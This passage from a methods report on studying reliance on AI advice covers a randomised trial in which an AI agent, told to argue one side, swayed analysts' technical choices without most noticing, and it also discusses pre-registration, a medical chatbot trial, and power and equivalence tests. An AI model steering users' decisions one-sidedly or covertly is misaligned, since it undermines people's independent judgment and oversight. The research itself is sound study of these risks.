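Suppose the agent has no influence, and 80% of analysts prefer yield per hectare. Then 80% will choose it when the agent favours it, and 80% will also choose it when the agent favours the other measure. Because the coin decides who gets which agent, the analysts' own preferences should be about the same in both groups. If the groups choose differently by more than chance would explain, the agent must have caused the difference. The researchers measure this gap with the flip rate:

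f = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when it favours B

With groups of equal size, the share of choices that match the agent's lean is (1 + f) / 2, where f is the flip rate. On the four technical decisions f was 0.72, which gives the 86% in the headlines. The flip rate is easier to interpret. Assuming nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, 72% of the choices would have gone the other way if the coin had landed differently. The other 28% would have been the same either way, and half of those matched the agent by chance.

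This design also doesn't require participants to answer first without the AI. Kokje and colleagues needed that first answer to find out how often people would have agreed with the AI anyway, but here the comparison between groups subtracts that agreement. Participants could therefore use the agent from the start, as they would at work. However, the flip rate describes the group as a whole, so we can't tell which choices the agent changed.

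The flip rate also can't show whether analysts were wrong to follow the agent, since both options were defensible. Someone without a strong view can sensibly accept a good argument for either option. A human colleague might have been just as influential, but the trial had no human adviser for comparison. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or just went along. A flip rate of zero wouldn't necessarily be good, since analysts who ignored every argument would also produce it.

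Sabour and colleagues could call their participants' choices mistakes because they had designed one option to be the best. That ranking relies on the researchers' judgment. Nonalgorithmic lists the inferior options for personal problems as avoidance, venting without reflection and self-blame, but avoiding the other person for a few days may be sensible after some quarrels.

### The four registered estimates

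Herdağdelen and colleagues registered four quantities, all of them effects of the agent's lean in percentage points.

| Outcome | Effect | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices on the four technical decisions | +72 | < 0.001 | 60 to 83 |
| Final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 | roughly −1 to 35 |
| Recommending against one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 | roughly −5 to 51 |
| Switching after taking a side | +53 | < 0.001 | roughly 29 to 77 |

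The interval for the technical decisions comes from the paper, as reported by 新智元. The other three are approximations. The intervals for the two recommendation outcomes are calculated from the p-values, assuming the tests were two-sided, and would be wider if the tests were one-sided. The interval for switching is calculated from the percentages below and treats the cases as independent, although one analyst could contribute several.

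When the agent favoured rolling out the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing it. The researchers suggest that by this stage the analysts already had an estimate and had little left to decide beyond comparing it with the board's threshold. That is plausible, but the trial was too small to rule out a large direct effect.

An analyst recommends against their own estimate if, for example, they find a 6% gain and still advise the board to discontinue the service. Of the four outcomes, this comes closest to measuring a mistake, because the recommendation can be checked against the analyst's estimate and the threshold. The result is also one of the least certain. An effect of 23 points would be worrying if it were real, and a larger trial could test for it as the main outcome.

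The switching result comes from 38 cases in which an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts changed their minds in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed. The 6% is a baseline for how often people switch without being contradicted, which Soleimanof and Neufeld's study of confidence lacks. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent then argued for different options on two of the decisions, and the analyst said they would use its recommendation.

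These 38 cases are fewer than a fifth of the 200 technical decisions, and people who state a view early may be unusual. Someone also had to judge from each conversation record whether the analyst had already taken a side, which leaves some room for interpretation.

That matters because the researchers registered their plan with the Open Science Framework, a public archive, after the first 17 participants had begun, according to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The registration therefore can't establish that they chose every outcome and definition before seeing any data. The late timing does little to weaken the 72-point result, which is too large to come from a convenient choice of analysis. The two non-significant results also suggest that the researchers didn't just register whatever looked favourable. The switching result deserves more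 caution because it depends most on definitions.

### Influence through the earlier steps

The small direct effect on the recommendation may understate the agent's influence on it. In an analysis outside the four registered estimates, the leans on the technical decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

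If this pattern is real, the agent largely settled the recommendation before anyone discussed it. An agent that favours yield per hectare and enrolled farms could lead an analyst to a high estimate. The analyst could then apply the board's threshold independently and recommend a rollout. A supervisor who checked only whether the recommendation followed from the estimate would find nothing wrong.

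The 82% figure is exploratory, so it carries less weight than the registered results. Four leans can combine in 16 ways, so at most 50 recommendations left only about three per combination. A prediction rule fitted to so few people can do well partly by luck, unless someone tests it on other people. The figure also depends on the task, because each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points and the threshold was low enough for such a move to matter. In an analysis where every reasonable method gave a gain of about 10%, the same deference would not have changed the recommendation.

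### What the analysts reported

After the task, participants explained each decision in a questionnaire without access to their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their choices correctly, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Fifty-two percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

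The analysts may have known that the agent had influenced them, even though these figures might suggest otherwise. The questionnaire asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and a person who has been convinced by an argument will naturally give that argument and may not think to mention its source. The ownership rating was about the final recommendation, where the agent's direct effect was small and uncertain. An analyst could have known that the agent had guided the methods and still have felt, with some justification, that the recommendation was their own.

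Repeating the agent's argument is also weaker evidence of its influence than it seems, because there are only a few standard reasons for preferring difference-in-differences and a trained analyst would probably give one of them without help. To know how much of the 77% came from the agent, we would need to know how often analysts used the same arguments when they had not heard them from it. The nearly verbatim repetitions are harder to explain without the agent's influence.

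Still, the self-reports would have been a poor substitute for the coin flips, because only 15% of participants credited the agent with influencing them. Confidence was no more informative. On a scale from 0 (a coin toss) to 100 (staking one's professional reputation), analysts who followed the agent on all four technical decisions averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73.

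### Eleven analysts without AI

Of 61 analysts recruited, 11 did the same task without AI. Reviewers checked the reports for serious errors in method or code without knowing which group each report came from.

| | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 50 | 11 |
| Reports with serious errors | 3 (6%) | 6 (55%) |
| Median time | 65 minutes | 90 minutes |

A difference in error rates this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But 新智元 reports that the 11 chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the other 50 in ways that affected their work, such as being less used to current software. Because the group is so small, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. The agent may well have prevented many errors, since it is built to write correct code, but measuring how many would require random assignment.

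*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) points to a risk that this comparison can't reveal. In it, 20 professionals used the same AI agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and completed less as a result. The two findings are compatible, because an agent could reduce errors on average while the people who delegate the most miss the errors that remain.

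The comparison also shows that a task can have right answers in only some of its parts. Reviewers could identify broken code or an invalid calculation, but they had no basis for calling yield per hectare right or wrong. A study of open-ended work can therefore report both an error rate and a flip rate, and an agent may well lower the error rate while having a high flip rate.

### An agent told to take sides

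The main limitation of the trial is that the agent had instructions to argue for one option. KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other, and that in 39% of the decisions the participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The 72 points therefore measure the influence of a one-sided agent, and an agent that laid out both options would probably have had less influence.

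Ordinary agents do have preferences, though. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it any, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A single analyst would not notice that these preferences can make different analysts' choices more alike. If analysts were evenly split on each of the four technical decisions and chose independently, two of them would make the same four choices about 6% of the time (1/16). If both used an agent with the same preferences and each followed it on 86% of decisions, they would match about 33% of the time. A board that asked for a second opinion might take this agreement as confirmation, even though much of it came from the shared agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the researchers warn of such a false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

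*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gives some reason to think that these preferences come more from the model than from its user. It draws on a project in which many teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The human researchers' attitudes to immigration were a major reason their estimates differed. But when the instructions to two AI agents included an anti-immigration belief, their average estimates hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Instructions about particular methods, like those in Anthropic's trial, may be much more effective than a general opinion. Fewer differences caused by ideology would be welcome, but readers would also see less of how much the answer depends on the method.

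It is less clear how the results would carry over to experts in their own field. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. An agronomist might have firm views about how to measure productivity. IT之家 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. But with 50 participants, the trial could have detected only large differences between such groups.

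Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first, but they tested neither remedy. The switching result suggests that asking first would help only partly, because the agent still shifted choices by 53 points among analysts who had already stated a view. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some analysts to an agent that asks first and comparing flip rates.

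### When the recorded answer is a poor proxy

Some decisions have a recorded outcome that looks like a right answer but measures something other than what people are trying to judge. In *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) call this mismatch "outcome measurement error". Experimenters who ignore it can mistake good judgment for under-reliance on the AI.

One example is a tool that helps social workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The tool predicts whether a child will be placed in foster care within two years, as a proxy for abuse and neglect. Social workers have said they sometimes override it because they are concerned with whether the child is in danger now. Suppose they override 20 of its warnings, and all 20 children later enter foster care. By the tool's measure, the social workers were wrong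 to reject its advice all 20 times. If 12 of those children were in no immediate danger at the time, the social workers were right about immediate danger in 12 cases and wrong in 8.

Young defendants often get high risk scores because youth is associated with re-arrest, but judges may treat youth as a reason for leniency. An experimenter who scores the judges against re-arrest will count that leniency as under-reliance, and might then redesign the tool to discourage it. If a judge and a tool both expect a defendant to reoffend, and the police wrongly arrest him, the experimenter will count the judge's reliance as appropriate even though the prediction was wrong.

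Past decisions also distort the record or leave gaps in it. If an investigation leads a family to get help and the abuse never happens, the warning that prompted it will look like a false alarm. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, so researchers can score its officers only on the loans they approved. Guerdan and colleagues point out that laboratory tasks such as estimating house prices or the nutrients in food mostly avoid these problems, and that measures of reliance that work there may fail in courts and welfare offices.

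Their argument could be used to defend almost any override as serving a goal that the data don't record. A judge who departs from a risk score may be weighing culpability, or may be prejudiced. To tell the difference, researchers have to say beforehand what a good decision would achieve and find some evidence of it other than the outcome the tool predicts. For the Allegheny tool, they could ask experienced social workers to judge a sample of cases for immediate danger without seeing the tool's score. Where the social workers disagree, the researchers should report the disagreement, since a majority vote would treat one answer as correct when the question is still open.

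Researchers could measure how strongly a tool influences social workers by randomly varying its advice, without relying on foster-care records. But with real families, this would be ethical only where either recommendation was defensible.

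## Pre-registration: a trial of chatbots as medical advisers to the public

Researchers who measure reliance in several ways can emphasise whichever result they like best once they have the data. Pre-registration makes this harder because researchers publish a dated plan of their hypotheses, outcomes and analyses before seeing any data, and readers can later compare the plan with the paper. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a pre-registered randomised trial of chatbots with 1,298 people in the UK. Chatbot users were no better than a control group at deciding what kind of care a patient needed, and they were worse at naming what might be wrong.

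### Ten patients and three chatbots

Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered.

Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed conditions that could explain the symptoms. A participant's list counted as correct if it included at least one condition that any of the four had named.

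The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three chatbots: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. People in the control group could use any source they would normally use at home, so the trial compared chatbots with people's usual sources rather than with no help. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

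| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 340 | 343 | 314 | 301 |
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model alone: right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Conversations that mentioned a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions per participant response (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

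With each chatbot, participants named a relevant condition in less than 35% of their responses. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If chatbot users named a relevant condition in one third of responses, the control group did so in about 47%.

Participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between any chatbot and the control group. Each of these comparisons has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, so the chatbots may have made participants' choices slightly better or worse. To show that the chatbots made no important difference, the researchers would have needed an equivalence test.

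In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out details the model needed. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also made poor use of the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, which is little better than picking at random from the suggestions. Wang and Baiocchi point out that a null result sometimes means that a tool's help was poorly delivered rather than absent, which seems to be the case here.

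People who had used GPT-4o were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes. All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. But Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models will help real users more.

### What changed after registration

Bean and colleagues registered their design, data collection and analysis plan with the Open Science Framework. They disclose two departures from it.

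The researchers had planned to recruit exactly 300 people per group, with each person giving two responses. During the trial, they had to replace 98 people because GPT-4o and Llama 3 sometimes failed to reply in time, and another 13 because a software error had put them in more than one group. They then changed the target to 600 responses per group, with at most two per person. As a result, 86 people in the Llama 3 group gave only one response, compared with two people in the control group.

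This change probably did no harm. It had a technical cause, and the number of responses stayed the same. The groups would differ slightly if people did better on their second scenario, but even a five-point improvement would shift the comparison by less than half a point.

In the second departure, the researchers added all the tests of models without human participants after registration. In some of these tests, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, compared with 35% for users, which is the most striking contrast in the paper. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but part of it may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, so longer lists had an advantage, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

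Another of the tests added to the original plan used GPT-4o to play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. This is a useful warning to anyone hoping to test a chatbot without recruiting people.

The article calls choosing the right course of action "a key metric" but does not label any outcome as primary. This matters because the two main outcomes differed. Chatbots were no different from ordinary searching in helping people choose a course of action, but they made people worse at naming a relevant condition. On their web page about the study, Bean and colleagues write that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". The results support this claim for naming conditions but not for choosing care.

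### False positives and selective reporting

Researchers who test ten unrelated outcomes of an intervention that does nothing have a 40% chance of at least one false positive, which they could then present as the main finding. Bean and colleagues compared their groups on at least eight outcomes, including participants' confidence and whether they would recommend chatbots to friends. Testing each of the three chatbots against the control group on all eight would take 24 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 71%. The true figure is lower because the tests overlap. For example, all three chatbots share one control group, and anyone who names two relevant conditions has also named at least one.

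The main result, on naming conditions, remains significant even under a strict correction for 24 tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.002, because its p-value was below 0.001 for every chatbot. The evidence was weaker that GPT-4o users tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group (p = 0.023). Bean and colleagues reported this difference as not significant, which is correct if the threshold is 0.017 to allow for three chatbots. A researcher who tested all three but published only the GPT-4o result could have claimed that chatbots make people more cautious.

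If a trial has ten equally important outcomes, the usual correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The trial then needs about 70% more participants to have the same chance of detecting a given effect. Researchers who name one primary outcome in advance can test it at 0.05.

Registration also helps when all the effects are real. The warning that Dan's designers added to the photograph task reduced both his over-reliance and his accuracy. They could truthfully report the first result and leave out the second. If they had registered accuracy as the primary outcome, readers would notice if the report left it out.

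### What the plan has to settle

A plan to "measure over-reliance", with no further detail, leaves most of these choices open. A more useful plan for a trial of Dan's warning might contain the following.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome and formula | Each participant's right final answers, divided by 40 |
| Cases that count | All 40 pairs of photographs, with a missing answer counted as wrong |
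| AI's error rate | Wrong on the same 8 pairs (20%) for everyone |
| Exclusions | People who fail an attention check before random assignment |
| Statistical model | One score per participant, then a comparison of the two group averages |
| Sample size | 175 people per group, for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 350 complete responses, with no comparison of the groups before then |

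The denominator needs particular care if the outcome is a measure of reliance. Dan's over-reliance was 55%, 25% or 7%, depending on which cases counted. If the researchers use RSR, they also have to state in the plan how they will handle participants who have no eligible cases. If the AI is wrong on only three pairs and people get 60% right alone, about 6% of participants will be wrong on all three (0.4³) and have no RSR. The researchers could leave those people out and average everyone else's scores, or pool all the eligible cases and calculate one figure for the group, but the two methods can give different results.

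Researchers can set the AI's error rate in advance if they write the advice themselves, but not if participants hold a live conversation. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when tested alone, but in only about two thirds to three quarters of their conversations with participants. For live chatbots, researchers should therefore state in the plan how they will score the advice that participants receive. For tools that give one recommendation per case, Wang and Baiocchi note that researchers can run the tool for the control group and record its recommendations without showing them.

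Exclusions can undo random assignment, as they did in Liu and colleagues' first experiment with fraction problems. Exclusions that can occur in only one group are especially risky. In Bean and colleagues' trial, only chatbot users could be excluded because a model had failed to reply. This would bias the results if failures were more common among certain people, such as those who wrote long messages. Excluding these users also means the results apply to chatbots that are working properly.

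The plan needs a statistical model because several answers from one person carry less information than the same number from different people. Bean and colleagues tested the 600 responses in each group as if they were independent, although they came from 301 to 343 people. In the worst case, everyone's second response would repeat the success or failure of the first, doubling the variance. The interval for the control group's advantage in naming conditions would then widen from 1.45–2.13 to about 1.34–2.31. The conclusion would still hold, but a result near the significance threshold might no longer be significant.

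A stopping rule sets in advance when data collection will end, so researchers can't simply continue until they get a significant result. If they test the data at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, their chance of a false positive is about 14% instead of 5%. They can look early if the plan sets a stricter threshold for each look.

The switching result from Herdağdelen and colleagues deserves some caution because they registered the study after 17 participants had begun.

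### Apartment prices and a failed prediction

Registration also records what researchers expected, so they can't later claim to have predicted a surprise. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is an early example from research on AI advice. In four pre-registered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model appeared to use two features or eight, and whether participants could see how it calculated the price.

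Before the first experiment, they registered three hypotheses:

- People would be best at guessing the predictions of a visible model with two features.
- They would also follow that model more closely than a hidden model with eight features.
- The groups would differ in how well they corrected the model when it badly overpriced unusual apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

The researchers did not predict the direction of the third effect, because someone who understands a model might spot its mistakes more easily but might also trust it more.

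The first prediction was right. The second was wrong, since people did not follow the simple, visible model any more closely. On the unusual apartments, people who could see the model's workings were less likely to correct its mistakes. Without a registration, the researchers could have omitted the second hypothesis and claimed to have expected the third result.

A second experiment with lower prices gave much the same results. In the third, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see its workings became better at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible calculations had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. To test this, they added a note in the fourth experiment that pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings almost disappeared.

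### Registered reports

An ordinary registration needs no approval, so a researcher can register a bad plan. In a registered report, a journal sends the research question, methods and analysis plan to reviewers before the researchers collect any data. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan and interpret the findings sensibly. The reviewers check both conditions in a second round.

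This removes much of the incentive to hunt for a significant result. It also lets reviewers improve the study while it can still be changed. Reviewers of Bean and colleagues' plan could have asked which outcome was primary, how the analysis would treat two responses from one person, and whether the trial should also test the models on their own.

A registered report makes researchers wait before they can start a trial. This may matter less than it seems for research on AI, because they have to wait in either case. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, and the journal accepted their paper a year later, when newer models were available. A registered report would move much of that wait to before the trial. The plan could then give a rule for choosing the chatbot, such as picking the free model most widely used on the first day of recruitment, and the results would be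 more up to date when they appeared.

### How often researchers register and follow their plans

*How effective is AI for evaluating open science practices?* (Lee, 2026) cites surveys by Tom Hardwicke and colleagues, which found that about 3% of psychology articles from 2014 to 2017 reported a pre-registration, rising to about 13% in 2022. The rate in human-computer interaction may differ, but many studies of AI advice use the methods of experimental psychology.

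Registering a plan doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. *RegCheck* (2026) describes papers with undisclosed departures from their registrations, and cites a study of PLOS journal articles which suggests that very few editors and reviewers look at registrations. Comparing a plan with a paper is slow, and some researchers may not realise they have departed from their plan.

*IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether language models leave out important medical information, shows how a small change to a registered analysis can affect the result. It has no human participants, but it includes a table that compares each registered analysis with the one the researchers ran. For one hypothesis, the plan was to average the scores for each scenario and exclude empty replies. The researchers instead analysed individual replies and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a score for harmful omission. Under the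 registered rule, only five of the six models passed the test, and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). The table includes this result, so readers can decide which rule is more sensible. A trial of AI advice could publish the same kind of table.

AI may make these comparisons much less work. *RegCheck* presents a tool that uses a language model to compare a registration with a paper. *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans* (Clemens and Mahajan, 2026) examines the use of AI for the same purpose in economics, where researchers call the registration a pre-analysis plan.

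AI has become very good at the related task of finding errors in finished papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested it on evaluations of public policy. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, but by July 2026 the best model found 99% in papers with a single error each. Departures from a plan may be harder to find, because the plan has to be specific enough to reveal them. A plan to exclude "inattentive participants", with no further detail, is consistent with almost any exclusion.

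Registrations also let readers look for results that were never published. BITSS's *Research-grade AI* describes a project to find out how many registered hypotheses in economics lead to public results. If a company registered five trials of a warning and published only the one in which the warning worked, a search of the registry would reveal the other four.

### Exploration and poor measures

Researchers can still run unplanned analyses after registering a study, and readers can see which ones were unplanned, although some researchers object that a fixed plan discourages them from following up surprises. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reanalysed their first two experiments after the fourth and found that the visible model with eight features had the worst results on several measures. They labelled this analysis as unregistered, so readers know to give it less weight. Their idea about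 distraction also began as an explanation for a surprise, and became much more convincing once they had tested it on new participants.

Bean and colleagues could not have kept to exactly 300 people per group without discarding usable responses or recruiting for longer. They explained what they had changed and why, so readers can work out how much difference the changes made.

The other objection, that registration can't repair a poor measure, is correct. If Buçinca and colleagues had registered the trust rating as their primary outcome, they would have had to report that the ingredient lists did best, although people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. Registration might even make things worse if researchers feel bound to base their conclusions on a measure they no longer believe in. They should still report the registered result, then explain why they prefer another measure and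 test that one in a new study.

It is better to find the problem before registering. Bean and colleagues ran three small pilot studies, then rewrote the instructions and addressed the participant as "you" in the scenarios. A pilot with a few dozen people can also test an outcome. Researchers may discover that almost everyone gets the right answer alone, leaving few cases from which to calculate RAIR, or that participants give the same confidence rating every time.

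## Planning for null results: five experiments on saying "I don't know"

A non-significant result can mean that a registered prediction is wrong or that the experiment was too small to test it. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that people with access to an AI would respond less to payment for accuracy. They tested this in three experiments, got a null result each time, and concluded that AI and payment act "largely independently". Their data are too imprecise to show that, but leave little doubt about the main finding that people with access to an AI almost stop saying "I don't know".

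### Six questions about films

The researchers ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 people and registered all but Study 1b, a repeat of Study 1a. Participants typed answers to the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any question. The primary outcome, which the researchers call judgment suspension, was the share of questions a person left unanswered. Two of the researchers coded the responses by hand, counting blanks, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" as suspension, and hesitant guesses such as "green?" as answers. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments had not measured whether people declined to answer.

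In each experiment, about half of the participants, chosen at random, had access to an AI. The researchers asked about details that online text rarely mentions, so that the AI would probably invent an answer. In Study 1a, participants with access could ask StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash the questions themselves. In the later studies, the advice was one of three answers that the researchers had recorded from the model for each question. Participants could choose whether to see the advice, except in Study 4, where it appeared automatically. In Studies 2 to 4, about half of the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

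| | Unanswered, no AI | Unanswered, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b (310) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 (812), unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 (843), unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (853), unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
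| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI answered more questions and got fewer right. Among unpaid participants in Study 3, the share of questions answered wrongly rose from 41% without AI to 88% with it. The share left unanswered fell by about 30 points, and the share answered correctly fell by about 17. A researcher who counted only right answers would therefore have missed most of the harm. Under the payment rule for paid participants, someone who declined every question would have broken even, but the average participant lost about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it.

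Only Study 2 asked people how confident they were in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among unpaid participants, average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it. Those without AI got 33% of the questions they answered right, which was close to their average confidence, while those with AI got 10% right. People who declined a question may have rated their confidence at zero, which would lower the average without AI, but even if they all did, the average for the remaining answers would be only 36. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* also found that people gained more confidence in themselves when the researchers randomly assigned them to receive AI advice.

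### A prediction that failed three times

The registered prediction for Studies 2 to 4 was that payment would make people decline more questions, but less so when they had the AI. In Study 2, payment raised the rate of declined questions by 3.8 percentage points without the AI and by 0.4 with it. The difference between these effects, called an interaction, was −3.4 points. A negative interaction means that the AI weakened the effect of payment, as predicted.

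| | Effect of payment, no AI | Effect of payment, AI | Interaction (standard error) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | +3.8 | +0.4 | −3.4 (3.4) | 0.312 |
| Study 3 | +8.9 | +6.2 | −2.8 (4.2) | 0.506 |
| Study 4 | +4.8 | +6.0 | +1.2 (4.3) | 0.784 |

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the data did not support their prediction. They also claim that AI and payment work independently, but this needs evidence that the interaction is close to zero, which a high p-value doesn't provide. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, describes a simulated experiment with a real effect that gave p = 0.028 on one run and 0.817 on another, when only the random sample had changed.

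Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* re-examined non-significant findings in that field. About a fifth supported the absence of an effect, and nearly two thirds were uninformative.

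### How large an effect could the experiments detect?

Power is the chance that an experiment will give a significant result if an effect of a certain size exists. Marcoccia and colleagues calculated that 648 people would give them 95% power to detect a "small" interaction, and they recruited more than 800 each time. Their definition of small was a conventional one, f² = 0.02, where f² is the variance that the interaction explains divided by the variance that remains unexplained. With four equal groups, this converts to

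interaction = 4 × standard deviation within groups × √f²

The standard deviation was 24 to 31 points, so a "small" interaction meant one of 14 to 18 points. But payment raised suspension by only 4 to 9 points without AI. If the AI had eliminated that effect, the interaction would have been −4 to −9 points, much smaller than the researchers had planned to detect.

Across the three studies, the average effect of payment without AI, weighted by precision, is about 5.6 points. If the AI had removed all of this effect, each experiment would have had only a 25% to 38% chance of a significant result, and the chance that none was significant would have been about one in three. If the AI had removed half of it, that chance would have been about 70%. The three null results are therefore much weaker evidence against such a reduction than they might seem.

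Interactions are hard to measure because they combine the random error of four groups. Andrew Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect in the same balanced experiment. If the interaction is also half as large, its ratio of effect to error is a quarter of the main effect's, and matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many people. With answers as variable as those in Study 3, an experiment would need about 3,700 people for an 80% chance of detecting that the AI had removed the whole payment effect, and about 15,000 if it had removed only half.

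Dienes argues that a power calculation should start from the smallest effect that would matter to the theory or the decision. For this theory, that might be a halving of the payment effect. Marcoccia and colleagues could not have known how large the payment effect was before Study 2, but they reused their power calculation for Studies 3 and 4, when they had an estimate.

### Testing for the absence of an effect

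An equivalence test checks whether an effect is smaller than a chosen margin, such as 5 points in either direction. The researcher starts by assuming that the true effect lies outside the margin, then tries to reject that assumption. The common version uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

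The paper doesn't combine its three interactions, but this is easy to do by weighting each one by the inverse of its squared standard error:

pooled estimate = Σ(estimate / SE²) / Σ(1 / SE²)

The result is about −2.0 points, with a standard error of 2.3 and a 90% interval from −5.7 to 1.7. That supports equivalence if the margin is 10 points and does not if it is 5. (The calculation treats the three experiments as estimates of one quantity, although they presented the payment and the advice differently.)

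The researchers should have set a margin before seeing this interval, because anyone who sets one afterwards can choose it to get the conclusion they want. A 10-point margin would have been too wide, since an AI that cancelled the whole payment effect would produce an interaction of only 5.6 points, which could pass as "no meaningful interaction". A 5-point margin is still generous, and meeting it with 80% probability would take about 5,100 people if the true interaction were zero. The three experiments had 2,508 people in total.

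In Studies 3 and 4, payment raised suspension by about 6 points among people with the AI (p < 0.001 in both), so the AI did not cancel the effect of payment in those studies, though it may have weakened it.

A Bayes factor is another way to interpret a null result. It compares how probable the data are under the theory with how probable they are if there is no effect. By convention, a factor above 3 is substantial evidence for the theory, a factor below 1/3 is substantial evidence for no effect, and anything in between is inconclusive. To calculate the factor, the researcher has to state which effects the theory predicts.

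Dienes analyses a similar experiment on whether distraction weakens the effect of a placebo on pain. The placebo reduced pain by 0.4 units without distraction, so distraction could weaken its effect by 0.4 at most. Treating every value from 0 to 0.4 as equally likely, he gets a Bayes factor of 0.29, which favours no interaction. By the same reasoning, the AI in Marcoccia and colleagues' study could weaken the effect of payment by anything from 0 to 5.6 points, and the Bayes factor is about 1.1. The data are therefore almost equally probable whether or not the AI weakens the effect.

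This method also lets researchers choose a convenient answer. If the theory allowed a weakening of up to 30 points, the factor would fall to about 0.22 and seem to support independence. But the theory would then predict effects several times larger than payment has ever produced. A registration that plans for null results should state the range of effects the theory allows, as well as the margin for any equivalence test.

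### Percentage points or odds

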